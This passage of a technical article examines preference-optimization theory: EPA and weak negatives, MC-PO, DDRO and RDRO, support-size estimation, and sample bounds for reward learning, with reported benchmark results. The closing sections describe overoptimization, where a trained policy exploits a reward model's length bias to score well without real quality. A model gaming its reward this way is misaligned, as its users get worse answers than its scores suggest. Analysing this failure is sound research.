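which is the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair minus a constant. Comparisons between pairs are thus a special case of energy discrepancy, so switching from one to the other cannot by itself make the estimate unique.

Hong and colleagues state in Theorem 3.2 that the minimiser is unique if $z$ always leaves some uncertainty about $y$, but their proof needs a stronger condition. If there are four responses and $z$ reveals only whether the favourite is in $\{y_1,y_2\}$ or $\{y_3,y_4\}$, two candidates always remain, yet raising the rewards of $y_3$ and $y_4$ by the same amount leaves the energy discrepancy unchanged. As with comparisons, the disturbances have to link all the responses. For example, replacing random tokens never changes a response's length, so it provides no information about whether people prefer long or short answers.

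A finite preferred set makes the reward harder to estimate. Every $z$ comes from a member of $D(x)$, so a response outside $D(x)$ affects the result only if it could turn into the same $z$ as some member. Two members of $D(x)$ are comparable only if they can turn into the same $z$, or if a chain of other members links them and each neighbouring pair in the chain can do so. If $D(x)$ contains a few very different answers, small edits won't connect them.

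Theorem 3.3 replaces the sum with random samples to get a practical loss. The error vanishes as the numbers of favourites and negatives grow, provided the disturbance is symmetric, meaning it turns $y$ into $z$ as often as $z$ into $y$. EPA uses one chosen response per prompt and at most 13 negatives in the published experiments, and its weak negatives are not disturbed versions of the chosen response. Hong and colleagues note that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. They rely instead on the rule of thumb that negatives should be varied and informative about the chosen response. They use strong negatives to provide the information and weak ones to provide the variety.

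### Treating the winner as a favourite

Energy discrepancy requires draws from $p(y|x)$, but a dataset provides only responses that were preferred over a few alternatives. Hong and colleagues introduce the finite-support assumption into EPA at this point, arguing that only finitely many responses could be better than the preferred one.

Finiteness alone does not limit the error, which can be large. In the dataset they use, the chosen response is the best of four. Suppose one in 100 responses that language models write for a prompt belongs to $D(x)$. Then the four include a member of $D(x)$ only 3.9% of the time, whereas a draw from $p(y|x)$ always belongs to $D(x)$. An even chance of including a member would require 69 responses per prompt, or about 690,000 if only one in a million belongs to $D(x)$. These figures depend on how often the models write a member of $D(x)$, not on how many members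 it has.

EPA has a better justification that doesn't need this approximation. The fraction in its loss is Luce's formula for the probability that a person picks $y_w$ from a finite menu. An annotator picked $y_w$ over the other answers to the same prompt, and would almost certainly have picked it over answers to unrelated prompts too. The chosen response only has to be the best on its menu. Since every menu is finite, the justification holds whenever the rewards are finite, even if $D(x)$ is infinite or empty.

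On this reading, EPA has the same ambiguity as DPO. Its loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses on the same menu, so a response that never appears on a menu can gain probability without changing the loss, as in Proposition B.5. Weak negatives add responses to the menus, but a dataset still contains only finitely many, so they reduce what Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination without removing it.

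### Results on UltraFeedback

In the December 2024 preprint, Hong and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. The dataset has four responses from various sources for each prompt. GPT-4 rated the responses, so the ratings reflect human preferences only indirectly.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges how often a model's answers to 805 prompts are better than its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Before preference training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.16%, a raw win rate of 5.47% and an MT-Bench score of 6.44 out of 10. The results after training were:

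| Strong negatives | Weak negatives | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.43% | 15.24% | 7.55 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.37% | 6.74% | 6.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.14% | 20.55% | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.20% | 19.26% | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.63% | 15.78% | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 (infoNCA) | 17.30% | 16.25% | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.03% | 21.44% | 7.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 21.31% | 20.13% | 7.58 |
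| 3 | 6 | 24.01% | 23.44% | 7.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.54% | 23.75% | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.58% | 22.78% | 7.43 |

Weak negatives alone barely improved the model, but they helped when combined with strong ones. In their main comparison on pairs, Hong and colleagues use two weak negatives, which raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 17.43% to 19.20%. The raw win rate rose more, from 15.24% to 19.26%, so EPA's answers were probably longer. With all four responses, adding two weak negatives raised the length-controlled rate from 17.30% to 22.03%. The baseline for that comparison, infoNCA, uses the same loss without weak negatives.

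The smaller gain could be due to chance. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and Hong and colleagues trained each model only once. They also chose the best of three saved checkpoints of each model by MT-Bench score, so those scores are not an independent test. The gain of 4.7 points with four responses is less likely to be due to chance.

Adding more weak negatives did not consistently help. On paired data, six weak negatives gave a lower win rate than DPO. With three strong negatives and eight weak ones, the win rate rose to 24.54%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.58 to 7.19. The score partly recovered with ten weak negatives. If extra negatives mainly brought the loss closer to the infinite sum, and a closer approximation produced better models, both measures should have improved.

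Hong and colleagues also gave DPO the same mismatched answers as ordinary rejected responses. Its win rate rose to 18.99% with one extra pair per prompt and 18.49% with two, so EPA's advantage shrank to 0.7 points when both methods used two weak negatives. They also tested a constant margin, which adds a fixed number to the rejected response's reward in the loss. Adding 1.4, for example, multiplies the rejected response's term by about four, as if the response appeared four times. A margin raised DPO to 22.33% without any weak negatives, and EPA with a margin reached 23.00%.

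Some evidence suggests that EPA recovers rewards better than DPO. Theorem B.4 requires the log-ratio reward to rise by one whenever the true reward rises by one. Hong and colleagues checked this on 500 test prompts with four rated responses each. The average correlation between log-ratio rewards and ratings was 0.47 for DPO and 0.58 for EPA. The average error of a line with slope one was 5.78 for DPO and 5.26 for EPA. Both methods are still far from the ideal. With $\beta = 0.01$, as in the main comparison, the probability ratio must change by a factor of $e^{100}$ for each point of reward.

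EPA also overfitted more slowly. DPO's MT-Bench score started to fall rapidly after the first pass through the data, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second. When Hong and colleagues varied $\beta$, EPA generally scored higher when the trained model was far from the reference model, and the two methods were indistinguishable when it was close. On grade-school mathematics problems, however, DPO raised accuracy from 42.1% to 46.3%, while accuracy after EPA was 41.9%.

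Weak negatives are probably useful, which is what these experiments test. Whether $D(x)$ is finite remains untested, because the experiments don't vary its size. EPA's loss makes sense as a model of choice from a small set of responses whatever the size of $D(x)$, and mismatched answers would be just as bad if people could prefer infinitely many good ones.

### Why negatives must cover the positives

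*Noise-contrastive estimation*, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, explains why weak negatives fail on their own. It fits a distribution by training a classifier to distinguish data from artificial noise. In the ranking version, the classifier sees one data point, drawn from a distribution $P$, among several noise samples from a distribution $\nu$, and has to find the data point. If all the noise samples come from $\nu$, the best score for $y$ is

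$$\log \frac{P(y)}{\nu(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

If $\nu$ is known, adding $\log \nu(y)$ to this score recovers $\log P(y)$. This works only if $\nu$ is positive wherever $P$ is. If a response appears in the data but never in the noise, it always identifies the data point, and training pushes its score towards infinity. If a response appears only in the noise, its score goes to minus infinity, which is correct because its probability under $P$ is zero.

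An ordinary language model gives every response a positive probability, so as a source of noise it covers any $D(x)$, finite or infinite. Answers to other prompts, by contrast, almost never include a sensible answer to the current one. If these weak negatives are the only ones, a classifier can succeed by checking whether the answer is on topic. The starting model presumably answered on topic already, which would explain why its win rate rose only from 8.16% to 9.37%.

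Positive probability is a weak form of coverage. If the noise source produces a response comparable to the chosen one once in $10^{10}$ samples, ten negatives per prompt will practically never include one, and training proceeds as if the supports did not overlap.

The formula also shows that treating winners as draws from $p(y|x)$ can bias the reward. If winners were such draws and the negatives came from a language model with distribution $\mu$, the contrast would learn $r(x,y) - \log\mu(y|x)$ instead of $r(x,y)$. Of two equally good answers, one that the language model writes 100 times less often would get a reward 4.6 higher. This bias does not arise if the winner and the losers come from the same source and the annotator picks among them by Luce's formula, because the source then affects them all equally. The symmetric disturbances in Theorem 3.3 also avoid the bias, though in a different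 way, but mismatched answers are not symmetric disturbances.

### Choosing negatives by contrastive divergence

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, put the source of the negatives into the model itself:

$$p_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\mu(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y'|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y')}}.$$

The weights $\mu(y|x)$, like the reference weights discussed earlier, keep the normaliser finite at the start of training. Chen and colleagues assume only that $p_\theta$ is positive wherever the optimal policy is, so they do not need a finite preferred set. They note that the assumption holds when the reference model is used as $\mu$.

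Training this model requires knowing how its normaliser changes with the parameters. The gradient of the normaliser's logarithm is the average gradient of the reward over responses drawn from $p_\theta$, but drawing from $p_\theta$ directly is impractical. *Contrastive divergence*, which Hinton proposed in 2002, approximates such draws by starting from a data point and taking a few random steps. Chen and colleagues take one step, in which they gather candidates from $\mu$, weight each by $e^{r_\theta}$ and draw one according to the weights. If three candidates have rewards 2, 0 and −3, the first is drawn about 88% of the time.

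When there is only one candidate besides the chosen response, the loss is again that of DPO. A rejected response thus works as a sample for estimating the normaliser. The most useful samples are *hard negatives*, rejected responses that the current model still scores highly. The method, MC-PO, draws negatives from a list prepared in advance, with larger sampling weights for responses the model scores more highly, and updates these weights as the model changes.

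Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient of the log-normaliser is correct on average if the chosen response comes from $p_\theta$. This does not show that training reaches the optimal policy. If the chosen response came from $p_\theta$, the gradient term that raises its reward would on average cancel the normaliser term, so the expected gradient would be zero. The model improves because chosen responses are better than its typical ones.

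The target also depends on where the chosen responses come from. Chen and colleagues' derivation samples them from the optimal policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If $\mu$ is the reference model, fitting $p_\theta$ to them gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta^2}$, which is optimal only when $\beta = 1$. With the same $\mu$, the fit gives the optimal policy for every $\beta$ if the chosen responses come from a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$. A person would supply such responses by scoring a very large number of samples from the reference model, each by its reward plus standard Gumbel noise, and choosing the one with the highest score.

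In the experiments, MC-PO beat ten earlier methods in five of six comparisons. Chen and colleagues trained two of their three models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt, and had another language model, Mistral Large, compare the trained models' answers with GPT-4's. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 35.8% with MC-PO and 33.7% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended requests, it was 63.8% with MC-PO and 60.3% with DPO. MC-PO's lead over DPO was larger for a version of Mistral-7B, at 5.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 10.7 on Arena-Hard, but DPO's results for that model varied between the three runs, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points.

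How the negatives were chosen mattered more than how many were used. With one, two and three randomly chosen negatives, the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate was 33.7%, 33.7% and 34.4%. With negatives chosen by MC-PO, it was 35.8%, 36.7% and 37.4%. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest weight gave the worst results, much as using only weak negatives did for EPA.

Negatives can also be too similar to the chosen response. Chen and colleagues made negatives by swapping two tokens in each chosen response. When DPO used only these negatives, the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.1%. The win rate was 23.6% when DPO picked at random from a list that included the altered response, and 29.0% when MC-PO picked from the same list. Swapping tokens is a symmetric disturbance of the kind Theorem 3.3 allows, so meeting the theorem's condition does not guarantee useful negatives.

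In an earlier version of their paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that MC-PO takes about 30% more training time than DPO. They also tested an online version of MC-PO, which generates new responses as the model improves. It raised a stronger Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 66.9% to 72.6%. DPO with the same kind of online data also reached 72.6%, but it scored 73.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 77.7% for online MC-PO.

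### Bounding density ratios

Estimating the reward by contrasting preferred and rejected responses can fail when the two groups overlap little. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* describes how DPO's log-ratio rewards can tend towards infinity, sometimes while the probability of preferred responses falls to zero. It proposes training the log-ratio reward to match the scores of a separate reward model.

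Another approach drops the Bradley-Terry model and uses two distributions, $p^+$ for preferred responses and $p^-$ for rejected ones. Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), which Higuchi and Suzuki introduced in 2025, estimates the ratio $p^-/p^+$ from separately labelled good and bad responses. If a response has probability 0.01 under $p^-$ and one in a million under $p^+$, the ratio is 10,000, and if its probability under $p^+$ is zero, the ratio is infinite. In practice, DDRO's gradients explode unless one modifies the loss, and with the modified loss DDRO is no longer guaranteed to converge to $p^+$.

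Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, use a ratio that cannot explode. Like DDRO, their method, RDRO, assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the two distributions, with a share $\alpha$ of preferred responses:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\, p^+ + (1-\alpha)\, p^-.$$

The *relative density ratio* $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$, even if the supports of $p^+$ and $p^-$ do not overlap at all. The trained model's ratio $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ estimates it. The loss is

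$$(1+\alpha)\log(1+\rho_\theta) - \log\rho_\theta$$

for a preferred response and $(1-\alpha)\log(1+\rho_\theta)$ for a rejected one. The first expression is lowest at $\rho_\theta = 1/\alpha$, so training stops raising a preferred response once it reaches that ratio. The second approaches zero as the response becomes less probable, so a response with a target probability of zero causes no infinite penalty.

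This upper limit restricts how far the target can rise above the reference model. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a response that the reference model writes 1% of the time can rise to at most 2%. By Bayes' rule, $p^+$ is the reference model's distribution after an annotator has discarded the responses they reject. If they always approve one answer and approve another half the time, the odds between the two change only by a factor of two. So $p^+$ describes acceptable answers, unlike the $p(y|x)$ of Hong and colleagues, which describes favourites. The support of $p^+$ can be infinite, because $p^+$ is never more than $1/\alpha$ times the reference probability.

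DDRO's error bound, by contrast, relies on an implicit finite-support assumption. It requires a number $m_+ > 0$ such that every response in the support of $p^+$ has probability at least $m_+$, so the support can contain at most $1/m_+$ responses. The same $m_+$ has to work for every prompt, which makes this assumption stricter than B.1. The bound is proportional to $1/m_+^2$, which is at least the square of the number of preferred responses. For a sentence with $10^{11}$ acceptable translations, that factor is at least $10^{22}$.

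Takahashi and colleagues prove a bound without $m_+$ on the squared difference between $\pi_\theta$ and $p^+$, averaged over responses from $p^+$. If the model can represent $p^+$, this error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{M}$, up to a constant, for $N$ preferred and $M$ rejected samples. But when $p^+$ is spread over many responses, even a poor model can have a tiny error. If $p^+$ gives equal probability to $10^{11}$ translations, a model that always outputs the same translation has an error of about $10^{-11}$. With 10,000 samples of each kind, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.01, so the bound can't rule out such a model.

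The practical benefit of the bounded ratio depended on the dataset. Takahashi and colleagues trained four models on two datasets and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs. UF-G has only a preferred or a rejected response for each prompt, while MIX-14K has both. DPO needs pairs, so it appears only for MIX-14K:

| Model | DDRO, UF-G | RDRO, UF-G | DDRO, MIX-14K | RDRO, MIX-14K | DPO, MIX-14K |
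|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 5.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-3B | 7.9% | 8.9% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3B | 12.1% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-8B | 15.7% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.1% | 16.0% |

On UF-G, the improvement over DDRO was statistically significant for both Llama models. On MIX-14K, the two methods were about equal. DPO, which had the advantage of knowing which responses were paired, did better than both on the Qwen models but worse on the Llama models.

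Takahashi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the share of preferred responses in each dataset, which was 0.39 in one and 0.5 in the other. They acknowledge that the right share may differ between prompts. The reference model might give few acceptable answers to a hard question and almost only acceptable answers to an easy one, but a single $\alpha$ allows the same maximum increase for both. In their tests, changing $\alpha$ had little effect on the win rates.

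## How much data a large finite set requires

DDRO's error bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of preferred responses, $K$, so a preferred set can be finite and still far too large to learn from. Knowing $K$, or at least whether it is finite, would help, but we cannot determine from data whether it is finite, and we can learn little about its size.

### Whether data could show that the set is finite

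Suppose researchers could draw favourites directly from $p(y|x)$ by asking many people for the best possible answer to one prompt. Any answers they collected could have come from either a finite or an infinite $D(x)$.

No finite sample can confirm or refute B.1, whatever test is used. Given any preference distribution with infinite support, one can keep finitely many of the most probable responses, which together hold all but $10^{-9}$ of the probability, and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. In a study with 1,000 draws, the original distribution produces a response from the missing tail about once in a million studies. Otherwise, its data have the same distribution as data from the truncated version. For a larger study, one can cut off a thinner tail.

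Samples can show that $K$ is large, however. Suppose 100 people each name a favourite and all 100 answers differ. If $D(x)$ had 1,000 equally popular members, each pair of people would match with probability 1/1,000, so we would expect about five matches among the 4,950 pairs. A sample would have no matches only 0.6% of the time. Unequal popularity makes matches more likely, so $K$ is probably above 1,000. The same calculation rules out every $K$ below about 1,700 at the usual 5% level, but it sets no upper limit.

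If $n$ people all give different answers, we can infer that $K$ is above roughly $n^2/6$. Showing in this way that a prompt has at least $10^{11}$ possible favourites, about the number of strings in the combined translation networks, would require about 775,000 people who all give different answers.

The *Good-Turing method* estimates how much probability belongs to answers that nobody has named yet. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of answers that occur exactly once divided by the sample size, which is the chance that an answer removed at random from the sample doesn't appear in the rest of it. With 1,000 equally popular favourites and 100 draws, about 91 answers occur once on average, so the estimate is about 91%, close to the true average of 90.5%.

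If all 100 answers differ, the estimate is 100%. It is also 100% when a dataset contains only one preferred response per prompt, as most preference datasets do, because that response occurred once. A single draw contains no information about how often answers repeat, so the estimate would be 100% even for a prompt with only one sensible answer. In that case it is no evidence that $D(x)$ is large.

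### Estimating the size of the set

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a region, as do linguists when they estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, point out that the task is impossible without a further assumption, because a distribution can have any number of outcomes too rare to appear in the sample. They make the usual assumption that every outcome with nonzero probability has a probability of at least $1/k$. This limits the number of outcomes to at most $k$, so the assumption is a stronger form of B.1 and can't be used to test it. The number $m_+$ in DDRO's error bound plays the same role.

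Under this condition, estimating $K$ to within $\epsilon k$ with a 90% chance of success takes on the order of

$$\frac{k}{\log k}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

draws. Valiant and Valiant had already shown that the number of draws could grow as $k/\log k$, more slowly than $k$ itself, but their methods needed about $1/\epsilon^2$ times that many. With fewer than about $k/\log k$ draws, no method works reliably. The best methods extrapolate from how many answers occurred once, twice, three times and so on.

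For $k = 10^9$ and an error of 10%, or 100 million responses, the formula gives 256 million before the constant in front of it is applied. Wu and Yang bound that constant between about 0.07 and 0.40 for large $k$ and small $\epsilon$, so the number of draws needed is roughly 17 to 100 million. Counting the different answers seen would take about 2.3 billion draws. Each draw would have to be a person's favourite answer to the same prompt.

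Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2024), in *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms*, don't assume a minimum probability, so they don't try to estimate $K$. They quote Good, who thought that one could usually find only "an approximate lower bound" to the number of unseen species. In their example, a collector with 10,000 jars wants a specimen of every fish species in a lake. The collector has to decide whether there are at most 10,000 species, or whether any 10,000 species would leave out at least 0.1% of the fish.

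For $n$ jars and a share $\epsilon$ of the fish, this takes at most on the order of $n\log(1/\epsilon)/(\epsilon \log n)$ draws. With a billion jars and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 1.1 billion draws, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The method also outputs a number that is at most $(1+\epsilon)K$ with probability at least 3/4. Unless this number reaches $n$, it is at least the *effective support size*, the smallest number of outcomes that together hold all but $\epsilon$ of the probability. As noted earlier, that size is finite even if B.1 fails, and it matters more in practice than $K$.

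### Ranking a billion unrelated responses

If $K$ is finite, an estimator that gives each response its own reward will converge to the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows, provided the comparisons link all the responses and the rewards are finite. But it may take impractically many comparisons to get close.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) derives the best achievable accuracy in the Bradley-Terry model. For $K$ items and $n$ comparisons, the average squared error per item is of order $K/n$ with well-chosen pairs. The maximum likelihood estimator achieves this rate, and no other estimator can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

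When two responses are equally good, a comparison is equally likely to favor either one, and it provides Fisher information of 1/4 about the reward gap. If a response is compared with $m$ opponents of similar quality whose rewards are known, the variance of its estimated reward is therefore about $4/m$, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 400 comparisons. Each comparison counts toward two responses, so a billion responses to one prompt need 200 billion comparisons, or 25 for every person on Earth. If Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons had all been about a single prompt, they could have involved at most 340,000 of the billion responses.

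Asking for a different kind of judgment doesn't change the rate. Shah and colleagues show that letting people pick the best of a few items, instead of the better of two, improves only the constant. The same is true of numerical ratings. A bad choice of pairs can make the error much larger. If the items form a line and people compare only neighbours, the errors add up along the line, and the average squared error is at least of order $K^2/n$. A billion responses would then need around $10^{20}$ comparisons.

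The rate also requires a known limit on how far apart the rewards can be. Without one, the worst-case error is infinite, because a very small chance of winning is hard to tell from an even smaller one with the data. A comparison between equally good responses carries about 5,500 times as much information as one between responses whose rewards differ by 10.

Error bounds for neural-network reward models can still grow with $K$. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) assume a finite set of responses, each with a reward that varies smoothly with the prompt. Their bound on the squared error, summed over all responses, is proportional to $\sqrt{K}/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures how well the comparisons link the responses. Each comparison involves only two responses, which limits $\kappa$ to at most $2/(K-1)$, so the bound grows at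 least as fast as $K^{3/2}$, or $\sqrt{K}$ when averaged over responses. Their experiments use only two possible responses, so they don't test this dependence.

Luo and colleagues also find that clear preferences help. They measure *regret*, the reward lost by picking the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the best one. In general, their bound on regret is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. If the best response almost always beats its rivals by a clear margin, the bound becomes nearly proportional to the squared error itself. A large $D(x)$ with many equally popular members lacks this margin, although mistaking one excellent answer for another does little harm.

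### Coverage

These rates assume that researchers can choose which responses people compare. In practice, language models generate the responses, so very unlikely responses hardly ever appear in comparisons. Theorists describe this with *coverage*, which is based on the ratio of a response's probability under the policy one wants to learn to its probability under the distribution that supplies the data. The strictest version uses the largest ratio over all responses.

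For a single prompt, the largest ratio is finite if the support is finite and the data source gives every member of it a positive probability. The ratio can still be very large. If the target policy should write some response once in 1,000 attempts and the data source writes it once in $10^{60}$, the ratio is $10^{57}$. B.1 also doesn't provide a common limit for all prompts.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a gentler version, the average ratio over responses from the target policy:

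$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

which they also average over prompts. This can be small even when the support is infinite and the largest ratio is too. Suppose the target gives the $i$th response a probability of $2^{-i}$ and the reference model gives it $2 \times 3^{-i}$. The ratio is $1.5^i/2$, which grows without limit, but its average under the target is only 1.5.

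The size of $D(x)$ need not affect coverage. If the target keeps the reference model's proportions inside $D(x)$ and drops everything else, every ratio equals $1/m$, where $m$ is the reference model's total probability on $D(x)$. With $m = 0.001$, coverage is 1,000 whether $D(x)$ has ten members or infinitely many.

To show how coverage enters a guarantee, Huang and colleagues study a variant of DPO called χPO. It replaces $\log \rho_\theta$ in the log-ratio reward with $\rho_\theta + \log\rho_\theta$ and limits how large the reward gaps can get. The extra term penalises the *chi-squared divergence* from the reference model, which is the same as $C^\pi$ up to constants. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the trained model's own reward gaps never exceed $V$. For any policy $\pi$ that one would like to match, with $\beta$ chosen to suit it, χPO falls short of $\pi$'s expected reward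 by at most an amount of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Matching a policy with ten times the coverage coefficient takes ten times as many comparisons.

The bound depends only on the coverage of the policy one wants to match. For DPO, the amount of data needed depends on the worst coverage of any candidate policy, because training may end at a policy that the data barely cover. This is one source of *overoptimization*, in which a model's true quality falls while its estimated reward keeps rising. The KL penalty only weakly prevents this. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can make a response up to about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model. With the penalty in χPO, the limit is about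 11, up to a constant factor.

$K$ does not appear explicitly in the bound, but the bound can still depend on it through $|\Pi|$. If each of $K$ responses can have any of ten reward levels, independently of the others, there are $10^K$ possible reward functions, and the logarithm of that number is about $2.3K$. A billion responses would therefore require billions of comparisons, even with perfect coverage.

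The factor $e^{2R}$ is a problem for B.2, because a reward of minus infinity outside $D(x)$ makes $R$ infinite. Even a finite penalty of 10 makes the factor $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential dependence on $R$ as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Shared features instead of separate rewards

Real reward models learn from far less data than these rates require. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset with $N$ responses has only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response appears in only one. Estimating a separate reward for each response from random pairs would take at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models.

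Reward models can handle large sets of responses because they don't treat responses as unrelated. A language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a function of these, in the simplest case a weighted sum $r(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Every comparison provides information about the weights $\theta$, which apply to every response to every prompt, including responses that nobody has seen. Sports statisticians have long used the same idea to predict how a new team will do from its line-up or its funding.

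Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the average squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs is then of order $d/n$. Their theory explicitly allows infinitely many responses. With $d = 2{,}048$ features and $n = 100{,}000$ comparisons, $d/n$ is 0.02, so the typical error is about 0.14, ignoring constants. With $K$ equal to a billion unrelated responses and the same number of comparisons, $K/n$ is 10,000.

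The rate improves further if only a few features matter. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, compare this to buying a smartphone for its price and camera without caring where it was made. If only $q$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, the best possible error rate falls from $d/n$ to

$$\frac{q\log(d/q)}{n}.$$

Trying every set of $q$ features would achieve that rate but take far too long. A practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The resulting estimate has error of order $q\log d/n$ if the features are not too strongly correlated in the compared pairs, and of order $\sqrt{q\log d/n}$ without that condition.

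Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on a Llama model with 2,048 features. It raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3% when they trained only the final layer and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. On one dataset, the method used about 4.5% of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5%, or about 154 features, after 3,200. If 154 were the true number, learning at the best rate would take about a fifth as much data as learning at the rate without sparsity. But the true number is unknown, because the count was still rising, partly because the method weakens the penalty as the dataset grows.

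With a deep network, the reward need not be a weighted sum. Sun and colleagues assume only that it is a smooth function of the features. Their measure of error in the predicted choice probabilities falls, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)s}{(1+a)s+d}}.$$

The smoothness $s$ is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the reward. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how rarely people compare responses whose outcome is nearly certain. The theorem also requires a suitably sized network with mostly zero weights, and training that comes close to the lowest possible loss.

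This rate does not depend on $K$ either, but it depends heavily on $d$. With $s = 2$, $a = 1$ and ten features, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. With 2,048 features, it takes about $10^{154}$ times as much. The theorem shows that deep reward models eventually converge, but it can't explain why they work with 100,000 comparisons. They probably do because the reward is much simpler than an arbitrary smooth function of 2,048 numbers. It may be nearly linear, for example, or depend on only a few of those numbers.

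Because the features are common to all prompts, the two responses in a comparison don't have to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues show that comparisons across prompts tend to involve larger differences in quality, which annotators judge more reliably. In their example with normally distributed rewards, annotators get 67.5% of pairs right, and 84.3% if the variance of the rewards is ten times as large. Larger differences help only up to a point, because the sizes of very large gaps are hard to estimate, and Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in reward.

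All these results conflict with the Infinite Preference Model, although none of the papers mentions it. The results assume bounded rewards, which make the model's sum over infinitely many responses infinite. B.2 does not resolve the conflict, because no bounded function of the features can equal minus infinity. Either a cap on response length or the reference weights would resolve it.

### Responses unlike the training data

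The $d/n$ rate applies to reward gaps like those in the data. Suppose one feature records the language of an answer, and people only compare English answers with each other. The feature cancels in every comparison, so the data don't determine its weight, and the reward of a French answer could be anything. Proposition B.5 describes the same ambiguity for an unseen response.

A finite preferred set can still cause trouble, since $D(x)$ might consist of a single answer in French. An infinite set of minor variations on familiar answers would cause little trouble for a reward based on features.

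For any number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a case with uneven coverage in which a model trained to pick the response with the highest estimated reward does, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best response. This happens because estimation error alone can give a rarely compared response the highest estimate. They propose *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. If the data cover the best responses well enough, the loss is then of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

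Length is a familiar example of a feature that fails outside the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model may learn that longer answers tend to win. Suppose it learns a bonus of 0.1 points per 100 tokens from answers of up to 500 tokens, where the bonus is at most 0.5 points. If it applies the same rule to a 10,000-token answer, that answer gains 9.5 points over a 500-token one, enough to outweigh almost any difference in quality.

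Reinforcement learning steers the policy towards such answers because it raises the probability of whatever scores well. The reward model is then less accurate on the optimised policy's responses than on its training data, a difference that *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the *reward-model generalization gap*. Tests on held-out comparisons can miss this gap because those comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, therefore advises developers to look for responses with unusually high rewards that independent checks don't support, and to evaluate the trained model with something other than its own reward model. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the model's responses during training. Huang and colleagues note that this reduces overoptimization but is often too expensive.
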